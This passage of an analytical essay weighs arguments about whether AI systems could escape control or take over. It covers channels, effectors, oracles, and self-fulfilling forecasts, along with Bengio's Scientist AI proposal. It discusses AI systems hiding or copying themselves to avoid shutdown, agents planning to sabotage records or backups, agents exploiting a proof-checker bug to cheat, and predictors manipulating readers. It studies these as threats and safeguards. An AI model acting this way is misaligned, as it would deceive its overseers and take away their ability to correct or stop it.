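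The law also leaves people time to stop. On Paul's account, this is because the law should treat citizens as responsible agents, who can respond to reasons, and give them a chance to correct their mistake before they do harm. The American Law Institute allows a defence even after the substantial step, provided that the person gives up the crime completely and voluntarily. Someone who stops only to wait for a better opportunity, or because they have noticed the police, can't use this defence.

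These reasons would apply even if a plan were very likely to succeed, and the legal line does not always match the danger. A plan may put nobody at risk until the last moment, when, as Paul notes, it is too late to intervene. Other plans are hardly dangerous even when attempted. She recalls that Carole Hargis and her lover tried to kill Hargis's husband by putting a tarantula in his blackberry pie, but the spider wasn't venomous. Under the Hawaii statute, a person who shoots a tree stump believing it is a human being is guilty of attempted murder.

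The drafters did consider danger. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's commentary, the test is meant to identify dangerous people by what they have already done, not by how close they came to success. The man who shot the stump may find a better target next time. The American Law Institute also lets a court reduce the offence when the conduct was so unlikely to succeed that neither it nor the person presents a serious public danger. A substantial step is therefore evidence that a person is dangerous, but the lack of one doesn't show that there is no danger.

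An engineer responsible for an AI agent can also act much earlier than a court. A court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt because it may send someone to prison. If the engineer finds a plan to disable the company's backups in the agent's notes, a small suspicion is enough reason to pause the agent, since a false alarm may waste only an afternoon's work.

### How a planner changes the odds

Paul reports that Yaffe tests whether someone is attempting a crime by asking whether they would complete it if they had the ability and the opportunity, made no mistakes in carrying it out, and didn't change their mind. The test assumes opportunity in order to isolate the person's commitment. To estimate danger, we have to ask how likely the opportunity is.

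The following calculation is illustrative, and all of its numbers are invented. Suppose harm by a certain route requires the system to adopt a harmful plan, to have a usable channel, and to get past the safeguards. Then:

P(harm) = P(plan) × P(channel | plan) × P(safeguards fail | plan and channel)

The vertical bar means "given", so the second term is the probability of a usable channel given that the system has adopted the plan. If the probabilities are 0.1 for a harmful plan, 0.2 for a usable channel and 0.1 for failed safeguards, the risk is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or one in 500.

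In these figures, the channel and the safeguards are independent of the plan. That would be reasonable for a passive hazard. Carlsmith contrasts nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, with power-seeking agents that would try to undermine our efforts to stop them. If the planner searches for channels and weak safeguards, and this raises the last two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3, the risk becomes 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.018. That is nine times as high, although the probability of the plan hasn't changed.

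Increases of this size wouldn't require extraordinary intelligence. If each channel has a 0.2 chance of being usable, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* channels is usable is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. For four channels this is about 0.59. If a safeguard fails one time in ten, the probability that at least one of three independent attempts gets past it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. Bratman uses the same logic in an example where a player aims at two video-game targets at once because two attempts give him a better chance of hitting one, though he knows the machines will shut down if he is about to hit both.

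The critic can fairly object that the attempts may not be independent. All four channels may run through the same gateway, so that blocking it blocks them all. Operators may also notice the first failed attempt and shut the system down. The third factor then stays at 0.1, and the risk is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.006, which is three times the original figure instead of nine times. How much a search adds to the risk therefore depends heavily on whether operators are monitoring the system.

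If there is no possible channel, the second factor is zero and so is the risk. Searching doesn't help the planner, because a hundred channels that each have no chance of working still give a total chance of zero. The planner can find a channel that its designers overlooked only if one exists.

Sienicki and Sienicki caution against multiplying risk factors without a reason, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Multiplication is justified here only because "channel" includes people who act on the system's output, so a computer's lack of an internet connection is not enough to make the channel factor zero.

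### Connected and sealed planners

The first-step reply works against the critics' argument when the planner is connected. Consider an agent that has an employee's login and has adopted a plan to sabotage its company's records. It hasn't changed any files, so its plan is in one sense still an internal state, but the login gives it a channel, and the plan may lead it to look for others. Its operators would be foolish to wait for the first damaged record before acting, particularly because stopping the agent later would not restore the records.

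The reply fails for a sealed system, because better planning can't raise the probability of harm above zero. Still, the system's intentions may matter to anyone deciding whether to connect it. If an engineer has to connect one of two sealed machines, and one of them has adopted a plan to sabotage any network it joins, the engineer has an excellent reason to find out which one has the plan.

The reply also fails when the system never adopts the plan. A language model may describe a burglary in detail for a novelist without any tendency to carry it out, and a chess program may examine a thousand moves it will never make. In such cases the first factor in the calculation is zero, no matter how good the plan is or how many channels the system has. A reader might still use the plan, but the intention would then be the reader's.

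## The argument that a machine without effectors cannot threaten anyone

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, argues that a machine would need far more than a network connection to endanger humanity. In his view, it would also need an enormous amount of machinery that can move things in the physical world, and something like an economy to keep that machinery running.

### Mueller's argument

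Mueller had written a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by May 2024, and he published *Artificial General Intelligence* in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in December 2025. AGI usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, although Mueller complains that nobody agrees on the definition. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024) lists the three fallacies he finds behind fears of extinction: that a machine could have general intelligence, that it would have human-like goals and a drive to preserve itself, and that superior calculation would give it power. The argument about effectors bears on the third fallacy, and a critic can use it without accepting Mueller's claims about the other two.

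Laid out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine can escape human control only by winning a fight over its off switch.
2. To win that fight, it "must have effectors".
3. To threaten humanity as a whole, and not just the person at the switch, it needs effectors on a vast scale.
4. Effectors on that scale need electricity, supplies and social systems behind them.
5. An AI system in a data centre has none of this on its own.
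6. Therefore, such a system does not threaten humanity, however well it calculates.

Georgia Tech's summary of the research gives robots as an example of the physical capability Mueller has in mind, and adds that a data centre would need human intervention to become all-powerful. His argument therefore combines two versions of the action requirement. The step about the off switch applies the effector requirement to a fight between a machine and its operators, and the step about electricity and supplies is close to the self-sufficiency requirement. A defender of the takeover argument might refute one and still have to answer the other.

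Much of the argument's appeal comes from ordinary experience. When a computer misbehaves, someone restarts or unplugs it, and the computer can't physically stop them. Mueller's example is a boat-racing video game in which an AI found it could score more points by circling the course than by winning the race. He blames a flaw in the reward, and says that computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does something wrong. This is clearly true of the boat game, since the AI knew nothing about its programmers and had no way to interfere with them. But the takeover argument is about systems with strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense, which could predict that someone would try to reprogram them and plan for it.

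### Staying on without a fight

Suppose an operator walks over to the switch to shut a system down. The machine would need a robot arm to have any chance of stopping her, so Mueller is right that it needs effectors in an open struggle in the server room.

The system may be able to avoid the struggle, though. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an off switch interrupts only a component that people know about. It doesn't guarantee that anyone has noticed the danger, that no other copies are running, that the people present have the authority to intervene, or that essential services could continue without the system. A program can hide its activities or copy itself without moving anything, and people can come to depend on it even if it does nothing to encourage them. According to *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, large numbers of users demanded that OpenAI keep GPT-4o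 when the company switched it off, although the model had not been trying to win supporters.

Mueller could reply that avoiding a fight is different from winning it, since every copy runs on a computer with a power cable, and once people know what is happening, they can track the copies down and unplug them. People may well be in charge ten years later for that reason, but a system that needs only three hours to do its damage could finish before they shut it down.

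### Machinery that belongs to someone else

Even if a machine needs effectors, it may not need to own them. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers took control of the refrigeration systems in hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature to as much as 50°C. According to retailers' figures in Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack*, the affected stores included at least 300 Intermarché and Netto stores, more than 100 Coopérative U stores and 80 Carrefour supermarkets. Prosecutors confirmed that the attack destroyed food and started fires at some sites.

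One store manager thought the attack had begun at about 11 p.m. His staff found out at 4 a.m., when a delivery driver saw that the heat had set off the sprinklers, which had flooded the stock room. Intermarché's chief executive expected losses of more than "tens of millions of euros" in a single day, according to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*.

The hackers didn't own the refrigerators or have to enter the shops. Authorities have not identified them, and press accounts of the attack describe no role for AI. But the hackers sent the stores only data, which an AI system could also send if it knew how. The attack may not have required much expertise. Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the security firm Synacktiv, said that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this", as Yeni Şafak reported in *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*.

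Long before that, a computer worm called Stuxnet damaged equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The worm, which came to light in 2010, changed the speed at which the plant's centrifuges spun while showing the operators normal readings. Analysts later estimated that it had put about 1,000 centrifuges out of action. Stuxnet is good evidence that software can break machinery, though doing so is not always easy. Unlike the supermarket attack, it took great skill and detailed knowledge of the plant, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

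A critic might answer that these cases support the effector requirement, because the food spoiled when refrigerators heated up, and refrigerators are effectors. The harm did come through machinery, and the exact form of the requirement counts machinery from the moment a hacker gains control of it. But the stores were already in danger before the attack, when the hackers had no effectors in France, only a channel and enough skill to use it.

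If the requirement means that a system must already control effectors to be a threat, it is false, because the supermarkets' attackers were a threat before they controlled anything. If the system only has to be capable of gaining control of effectors later, a machine with an internet connection can meet the requirement just as one with a robot arm does. The requirement would still exclude a system on a network with no vulnerable machinery, but few networks in a modern economy have none.

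Machinery taken over from other people can usually do only the job it was made for. A refrigeration unit can ruin food and perhaps start a fire, but it can't guard a building, repair a power line or replace a broken server. This limitation may not matter to an attacker who wants to cause damage, but a machine would need to get those tasks done to keep itself running.

### What an internet connection provides

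In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answer the "no body" objection by arguing that an AI system with direct internet access can do anything a remote worker or hacker could do from a computer. A remote worker can write software, manage a company's accounts, order goods and hire contractors without meeting a colleague in person. If an AI system can do these things too, lacking hands limits it about as much as being away from the office limits the worker.

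Some AI products already come with much of this access. Manus, the agent that Bengio and colleagues describe, makes purchases online. Such an agent doesn't have to break into anything if its user gives it access. When it orders a parcel, warehouse workers and a driver move it. People don't count as effectors, so even a harmless purchase shows that a system without effectors can affect the physical world.

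The comparison with a remote worker overstates some of an agent's abilities and understates others. The worker has a legal identity, can open a bank account in her own name, and can appear on a video call if an employer becomes suspicious. An agent usually relies on a user for these things, and the user can disconnect the accounts. But one program can run as many copies at once, which a worker can't do.

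An AI system with the abilities of remote workers and hackers could do what they do, including committing large thefts and destroying a company's records. But none of the world's millions of remote workers and many hackers has taken it over, so the comparison alone doesn't show that such a system could. To argue that it could, Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that the system would be much more intelligent than any human and would find options that people miss. Someone who rejects that assumption should still accept the first part of their reply.

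### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

The hacker half of the comparison is no longer hypothetical. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had observed "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers use frameworks, software that lets AI agents carry out the steps of an attack. Security specialists originally designed these frameworks for mock attacks that test an organisation's defences.

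The FBI published figures on one such framework on 13 November. Criminals and others had been using it since at least August, and in some intrusions they went from choosing a target to having administrator access in under three hours. In a campaign against financial institutions in South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. Attackers in another campaign tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 organisations. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) rightly cautions that these were attempts, not confirmed breaches.

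People direct these attacks, but they leave many of the decisions to the agents. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attacker who picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI model to find a way in. An analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike called the instructions rudimentary, as they didn't specify which services to examine or how. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a weakness. On 5 December the FBI issued a further warning, about campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. The attackers were using AI tools at various stages of their intrusions with limited human involvement, Hindustan Times reported in *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*.

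These attacks count against the effector requirement more directly than the hacked refrigerators do. A thief who copies the records of 67,000 people hasn't moved any physical object outside the computers. To keep the requirement, a critic would have to say that the victims suffered no real harm or count every computer as an effector. But if computers count as effectors, any system that can send a message to another machine has effectors, and the requirement becomes the channel requirement.

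The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave the agents no capability that a typical attacker would lack. The changes were in speed, persistence and cost. The agents also left many traces for defenders to find, and the agency thought that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

A sceptic about takeover can fairly cite these remarks as evidence that AI agents are not yet unstoppable hackers, but the remarks don't support the view that software can't hurt anybody. An attacker can get in through an old, unfixed weakness as easily as through a new one, and an agent that tries every weakness with little effort will find more of them than a person who gets bored. The remarks may also soon be out of date. The NCSC said that future frameworks might be quieter, and in early December it published another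 post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The attacks don't show an AI system forming its own hostile goal. In the cases above, a person wanted the data or chose the victim, and the agent worked out how to carry out the attack. In terms of the threat triangle, the autumn's events are evidence about capability and opportunity, but not intent. The AI-assisted attacks also took data and access rather than damaging machinery. The French attack did damage machinery, but without any known use of AI. That an AI agent could do the same is therefore an inference, though a short one, since the supermarkets' attackers apparently needed no more skill than these agents have shown.

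Records from Amazon bear on Mueller's point about supplies. Between 3 October and 5 November, the company recorded AI agents on decoy systems it had set up to attract attackers. According to IBTimes UK, the records described campaigns to steal login credentials for commercial AI models and use them to run further searches. Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved on other systems. If the records are accurate, software was helping to obtain the computing power it ran on. Theft can replace a budget for computing power, but the software still depended on people to build and staff the data centres, connect them to the grid and keep the power stations running.

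### Whether any channel is enough

Yudkowsky's June 2022 essay "AGI Ruin" had made a much stronger claim than the comparison with a remote worker. He wrote that a system with sufficiently high cognitive powers could use "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" to reach overpowering capabilities without relying on human infrastructure. Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel can carry in a given time. He doesn't say how much counts as medium, but he suggests in an aside that producing outputs that people look at would probably be enough for a system much smarter than humans.

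Yudkowsky contradicts Mueller on every version of the action requirement except the weakest. He accepts that the system needs a channel. But he argues that it doesn't need effectors at the outset, because it can use the channel to get some, and that its dependence on people wouldn't protect them for long, because it could build a replacement for the human economy.

Yudkowsky's example involves nanotechnology, or molecular-scale machines. A system with internet access emails designs to a commercial laboratory, then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know what the products are to combine them. The result is a very small factory that makes further machines, which copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air. The system then has effectors of its own on a vast scale and needs no power stations or supply lines. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound and expects that a real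 superintelligence would find something better.

If such machines are possible and a system could design them correctly without years of experiments, Mueller's premise about scale fails. For the first condition, Yudkowsky cites what he calls fairly detailed analysis of what nanotechnology could physically achieve. For the second, he points out that earlier critics doubted even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, until the AI program AlphaFold 2 did it. That example is a good reason not to declare scientific problems too hard for a machine. But predicting a protein's shape falls far short of designing a self-copying factory that works when a stranger mixes it together. Nobody has built such a factory, and people who design physical things generally learn a lot from failed prototypes.

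The word "sufficiently" also does a lot of work. Compare two claims:

- For each channel, there is some level of capability at which a system could use that channel to take over.
- There is a single level of capability at which a system could use any medium-bandwidth channel to take over.

Yudkowsky's wording suggests the second, stronger claim, which implies that above a certain level of capability, operators gain nothing by choosing one ordinary channel over another. Under the first claim, restricting the channel could raise the level a system would need, and so keep people safe from any system below it. Neither claim specifies the level. If a system with an internet connection fails to take over, Yudkowsky can say that it wasn't capable enough, so today's agents can't refute his view. Their existence doesn't confirm it either.

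Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious. Replying to the objection that AI has no body, they describe a body as one channel of influence alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. They write that a robotic body can add to a system's options, but that a system can have serious effects without one. Up to this point, they agree with Yudkowsky and Soares.

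Sienicki and Sienicki cite two experiments, ReAct and Toolformer, which show that a language model's text can operate tools. ReAct had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions in a test environment, and Toolformer trained a model to decide when to call outside software and how to use the results. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, the experiments don't show that a model could act without restriction or reliably run critical infrastructure. What a system can do in the physical world depends on which actions its interfaces permit.

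They also ask for separate evidence at each stage of a route to catastrophe. Someone who proposes a route should be able to say what would start the failure, how it would spread, which barriers would have to fail, what would happen to survivors, and why they could never recover. Evidence that a cyberattack can spread from one company to its customers helps show how a failure would spread, but does very little to show that survivors could never recover.

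A defender of Yudkowsky's view could object that this standard is too strict. A weak chess player can be confident that a grandmaster will beat him without being able to name the moves, and we may be in a similar position with a machine smarter than us. The analogy has some force, but it assumes that the weaker side cannot refuse the game or limit the pieces on the board. We know the grandmaster will win because both players start with equal material and the result depends almost entirely on skill. A contest over the physical world also depends on who starts with the factories, the fuel and the soldiers, so Sienicki and Sienicki's demand for evidence at each stage seems reasonable there.

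### Robots and software updates

The starting position may change as robots become more common, because they would give a hacker more useful machinery than refrigerators do. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from embodying hostile AI. They count autonomous cars, drones, and household and business robots, and say millions were in use as of September 2025. Their projections for the rest of the decade have robots far outnumbering the US federal workforce, civilian and military.

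The danger comes from combining robots with an AI system that can direct them intelligently. Ordinary malware might make a delivery robot stop or crash, but a capable AI system that took over the robot could give it new instructions as the situation changed. Vermeer and colleagues compare a robot hijacked this way to an insider threat, a trusted employee who is secretly working for someone else, because people have already let the robot into their homes and workplaces. If many robots share a vulnerability, an attacker could attack them all at once. They mention a rogue AI agent as a possible attacker, alongside criminals and hostile states.

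Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar prediction, and add that software seems to limit today's robots more than hardware does. If they are right, a better AI system would make existing robots more capable as soon as it controlled them. They also think hacking may be unnecessary, since AI companies might put their systems in charge of fleets of robots.

The RAND paper is less alarming than its title suggests. Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts, and think existing security practices could reduce the risks if people applied them properly. They recommend designing robots for specialised tasks, so that a hijacker would gain less. They worry most about robots that can move freely and handle objects skilfully, and the market for humanoid robots was still young when they wrote. They report that experts disagree about whether and when AGI will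 arrive.

Their estimates of possible damage depend on who is behind the attack. They think individual criminals could stalk or assault people, and perhaps cause a single event with mass casualties. Organised groups could cause several such events. They list general warfare only for hostile states, although they allow in the paper's text that a misaligned AGI might coordinate attacks of that size too. So although they take hijacked robots very seriously, they expect the worst outcomes to need an organisation with large resources, or a machine that could do the work of one.

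Whether a system meets the effector requirement depends little on the number of robots. It could do serious harm through computers and refrigerators before there were any robots to hijack. Robots matter more for Mueller's further claim that a threat to humanity needs effectors on a vast scale, because they are the effectors most likely to become both numerous and versatile.

### The problem of scale

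Mueller's argument is still useful without the assumption that effectors have to belong to the machine. A machine can do serious harm without effectors of its own, and theft and sabotage of records don't require any. But a takeover has to last and include nearly everyone. A machine that could ruin a supermarket chain's stock would be dangerous but nowhere near capable of a takeover.

Defenders can partly answer this by pointing out that damage can be much larger than the action that caused it. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that in a vulnerable enough network, a single action could set off failures that keep spreading through existing connections, even if the AI system has stopped running. The French attack was widespread for a related reason. Tellier explained that companies save money by managing many refrigeration systems from one place, which creates single points of failure. An attacker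 may therefore need far fewer effectors than Mueller supposes to do damage across a country.

However, damage is easier to spread than control. Mueller also stresses that AI is not a single, uniform being. A system that reads medical scans and a system that drives a lorry have different owners and follow different rules, so it would be a mistake to treat all the machinery that AI runs as one army. Systems built on the same model might make the same errors, and Sienicki and Sienicki allow that separate systems might coordinate. But anyone who predicts that they would act together against people needs to explain how.

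After the attack in France, technicians had to inspect and restore the refrigerators one site at a time. The work was slow and expensive, but nothing prevented them from doing it. To keep control of the stores, an AI system would have had to keep the technicians out, which would have required machines or willing people to guard hundreds of doors.

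## Systems that only answer questions

To keep an AI system from hijacking machinery, its owner can disconnect it from the internet, take away its tools and logins, and leave it only a screen on which to answer questions. The literature often calls such a system an oracle. It has no effectors and no network through which to seize any, so it can affect the world only if a person reads an answer and acts in response. Oracles are therefore a hard case for defenders of the takeover argument, who have to explain how such a system could hurt people who are free to ignore it.

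### Sealed and useless, or useful and connected

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, study an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions, and they find that even this AI is hard to control. Its owner could make it safe by cutting off the answers too, but the sealed system would be useless, because if it worked out a cure for a disease, nobody would learn of it.

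People can benefit from an AI system only if someone sees something it produces, even if that is just a record of how it behaves inside a simulated world. What they see may change what they do next, which gives the system a way to affect the world. A system sealed off completely enough to prevent this would be useless to its owner.

This dilemma proves less than it seems to, because meeting the channel requirement only means that we can't rule a system out as a threat from the start. A pocket calculator also meets the requirement, since people act on its results, and nobody considers calculators a threat.

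An owner can also make the channel very narrow. If the system must choose one of eight prewritten answers, each reply carries three bits of information, which is too little for a persuasive letter or the design of a machine. Yudkowsky's claim about "medium-bandwidth" channels presumably doesn't cover a channel this narrow. But the risk also depends on what people use the answer to decide. A single bit is enough to do great harm if the question is whether incoming missiles are real.

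### Plans that nobody can check

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. One of his complaints was that it neglected the difference between tools and agents. He pointed out that Google Maps is far better than he is at planning routes, but it doesn't drive the car. An agent calculates which action would best achieve a goal and then performs it, while a tool does the same calculation but displays the result, along with likely effects and alternatives, so that the user can decide what to do. Karnofsky thought that a very powerful AI could also work as a tool, and that this might avoid much of the danger of giving a machine its own goals.

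Yudkowsky replied the next month, objecting among other things that people can't judge a sufficiently complicated plan by looking at it. A driver can assess a suggested route because she knows what roads are and cares about only a few things, such as time, distance and tolls. A plan for eliminating a disease might have thousands of steps and millions of effects. The tool can't list them all, so it has to pick out the ones its user would care about. To do that well, it needs much of the knowledge of human values that Karnofsky's proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

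Suppose a tool designs a chemical that kills mosquitoes very effectively. It reports the cost, the speed and the number of lives saved, but not that the chemical also kills bees, because nothing in its instructions or training marked bees as important. Karnofsky's tool would have answered honestly if the user had asked about bees, but she would have had to think of the question first.

The volume of output can have the same effect. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, mentions an AI run that translated a 500,000-line software project into another programming language in less than two weeks. A reviewer who read 200 lines an hour would need 2,500 hours to check it, which is more than a year of full-time work, and few companies would wait that long.

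Karnofsky's side has a good reply for answers that can be checked, such as mathematical proofs. A proof may be very hard to find but easy for a computer to check. Many of the AI-written mathematical manuscripts that Genewein and colleagues mention come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step, so mathematicians who use these proofs don't have to trust the system that found them.

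People who use a program to check an AI's proofs still have to trust that program. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the conference organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Developers can fix a faulty proof checker, but there is no comparable program for checking a plan to reform a health service. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for answers of that kind.

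### Answers chosen for their effects

The mosquito plan does harm through an omission. A more worrying system would choose its answers because of what readers will do with them.

Suppose an engineer asks two programs which of several bridges is safer. The first estimates the strength of each bridge and names the strongest. The second predicts what the engineer will do after each possible answer, and gives the answer that leads to the result that best meets its own objective. Only the second is an agentic planner in Carlsmith's sense, but the two may give the same answer most of the time, so their owner could use the second for years without noticing the difference.

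Genewein and colleagues use "agent" more broadly. They count a question-answering language model in continuing contact with the world as an agent, though text is its only kind of action and it has less control than other agents. The first program is also an agent in their sense, but the difference between the two programs still matters for safety.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which current training could produce the second program by accident. First, a model that learns to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Second, developers usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. A rating is an effect of the answer on its reader, so this training favours answers for their effect on people, whether or not they are true. One known result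 is flattery, which can do harm when a vulnerable user seeks approval for a dangerous plan.

Genewein and colleagues argue that even a system whose only goal is to minimise its future prediction errors has reasons to manipulate people. It could reduce those errors by making the world more predictable, or by getting its users to ask easier questions. Suppose half the questions are about coin tosses and half are about whether the sun will rise. If we measure error by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, the best possible forecast of a coin toss has an average error of 0.25, while the sunrise forecasts have practically none. The overall average is 0.125. If the system made its answers about coins so tedious that only one question in ten concerned them, the average would fall to 0.025, although its forecasts would be no better.

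Thorstad's objection to instrumental convergence, that a system might not do something just because it would help, applies here. A model trained only on a fixed collection of old questions has never been rewarded for influencing the next one. Developers can also build "myopic" systems, which optimise only for immediate results, and Genewein and colleagues allow that these may avoid some of the usual dangerous subgoals. A system scored on one answer at a time gains nothing by influencing later questions, but it could still gain by influencing the event it has to predict.

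### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

Suppose a regulator asks a system how likely depositors are to rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank this week, and publishes the answer (the figures here are invented). If the published forecast is a 10% chance of a run, most depositors stay calm and the chance is 10%. If the published forecast is 98%, depositors hurry to withdraw their money before everyone else does, and the chance is 98%.

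Both forecasts are accurate, since each gives the correct probability once people have heard it. However, they don't get the same score. With squared error, where a run counts as 1 and no run as 0, the expected errors are:

- "Run unlikely": 0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.09
- "Run likely": 0.98 × (0.98 − 1)² + 0.02 × (0.98 − 0)² = 0.0196

A system that picks the forecast with the smaller expected error will announce the run. By doing so, it raises the chance of a bank failure by 88 percentage points without lying, and an auditor who compared its forecasts with events would rate it highly.

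Rewarding accuracy favours whichever outcome is easier to predict, so the system's choice of forecast doesn't require any hostility towards banks. When a forecast gives the correct probability *p*, its expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at one half and falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain. If the calm forecast had reduced the chance of a run to 1%, its expected error would have been 0.0099, and the system would have chosen that forecast. The logarithmic score, another common measure of accuracy, leads to the same choice as squared error in the original example.

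Forecasters like these measures because they encourage honesty. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 30% gets the best expected score by saying 30%. But that holds only if the forecast can't affect the event, as with rain. A forecast of a bank run can help cause one by leading people to withdraw their money.

Developers could unintentionally produce a system that announces runs. If they release several versions of a model and keep the one whose forecasts did best last month, they will tend to keep versions whose forecasts make events more predictable. After enough rounds, the model they keep may do this reliably, although nobody programmed it to influence anything.

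One remedy is to train the system to answer as if nobody would read its answer. A random device occasionally erases the forecast before anyone sees it, and the trainers score only the erased forecasts. An erased forecast can't start a bank run, so the system gains nothing by trying to cause one. Its published forecasts then describe what would have happened if nobody had read them, which may differ from what happens once people read them.

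### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio has based a larger research programme on this separation of predicting from influencing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty, so that the system didn't treat its leading theory as a fact.

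Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for a Scientist AI. It could help human researchers by suggesting hypotheses and experiments. It could act as a guardrail for AI agents, estimating the probability that a proposed action will do harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. It could also help people build more intelligent systems safely. As a guardrail, it must understand agents, including deceptive ones, but Bengio and colleagues maintain that it can do this without being an agent itself.

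To guard against a hidden agent, the 2025 proposal has the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. The question about the bank then has one answer, because no published forecast could start or prevent a run, so the system can't choose between two self-fulfilling forecasts.

Publishing a forecast can be unsafe even when the system predicts only what would happen if it didn't exist. Suppose the chance of a bank run would be 30% without the system. The system honestly forecasts 30%, the regulator publishes the figure, and alarmed depositors push the chance up to 90%. The forecast was correct for a world without the system but far too low for the real one. Bengio and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, suggesting that a second copy of the system could check whether releasing a prediction would influence the world in unacceptable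 ways, such as by swaying an election, and withhold it if so.

They also claim that a Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, because its training would have a single best solution and extra computation would bring the system closer to it. They say that current systems, by contrast, tend to become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computation. The 2025 proposal did not describe the training precisely enough for readers to check much of this.

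### Training that ignores consequences

The 2026 paper gives such an account for one component, the Predictor. The Predictor takes a statement and some background information and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with broad initial beliefs and updating them on all the evidence in a fixed dataset.

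Before training, the developers would have to label the data to distinguish facts from claims. They would enter a direct measurement as a fact, but a line from the Flat Earth Society's website only as a record that the society made the claim, and the Predictor would have to infer whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues hope that this will stop the Predictor from picking up human goals. When a person in the data writes "I don't want to die", the Predictor would treat the sentence as something to explain, not imitate.

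The central requirement is that developers must not reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of the actual or expected effects of its answers. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to a preferred result. It also rules out keeping the version whose forecasts did best after release, a practice that seems harmless but caused the problem in the bank example.

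The Predictor can still learn about consequences. Someone may ask it what would happen if the regulator published a forecast of 98%, and training should make it answer correctly. But it never receives a better score for causing or preventing a run with its forecast. If a run happens, the developers may add a record of it to a larger dataset and train a new Predictor on that.

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. They consider shuffles of future events that leave the past unchanged and swap only outcomes that were equally probable under the initial beliefs. Training ignores consequences if it works exactly the same way after any such shuffle, because a process that preferred one of two equally probable outcomes would work differently once they were swapped. They prove that the Bayesian posterior has this symmetry.

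Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at every step, in a direction that the published forecast can influence. Reversing up and down leaves the example unchanged. A Predictor with the required symmetry therefore can't keep steering the number toward 5, because any pull toward 5 would have to be matched by an equal pull toward −5. It could still steer the number toward zero, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry protects people only from outcomes that have a separate, equally probable mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not analysed how much protection this gives in realistic cases.

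### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

Even if nothing in the training rewards influence, it might produce a dangerous Predictor by chance. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, with the guardrail in place, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than an allowed amount compared with never answering at all. The theorem is:

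P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

The Predictors that random initial settings could produce can be grouped by how far they are from the training target. R is the largest proportion of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply the proportion of dangerous ones in a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The limit applies at every step of training, so it also covers a Predictor that developers release early.

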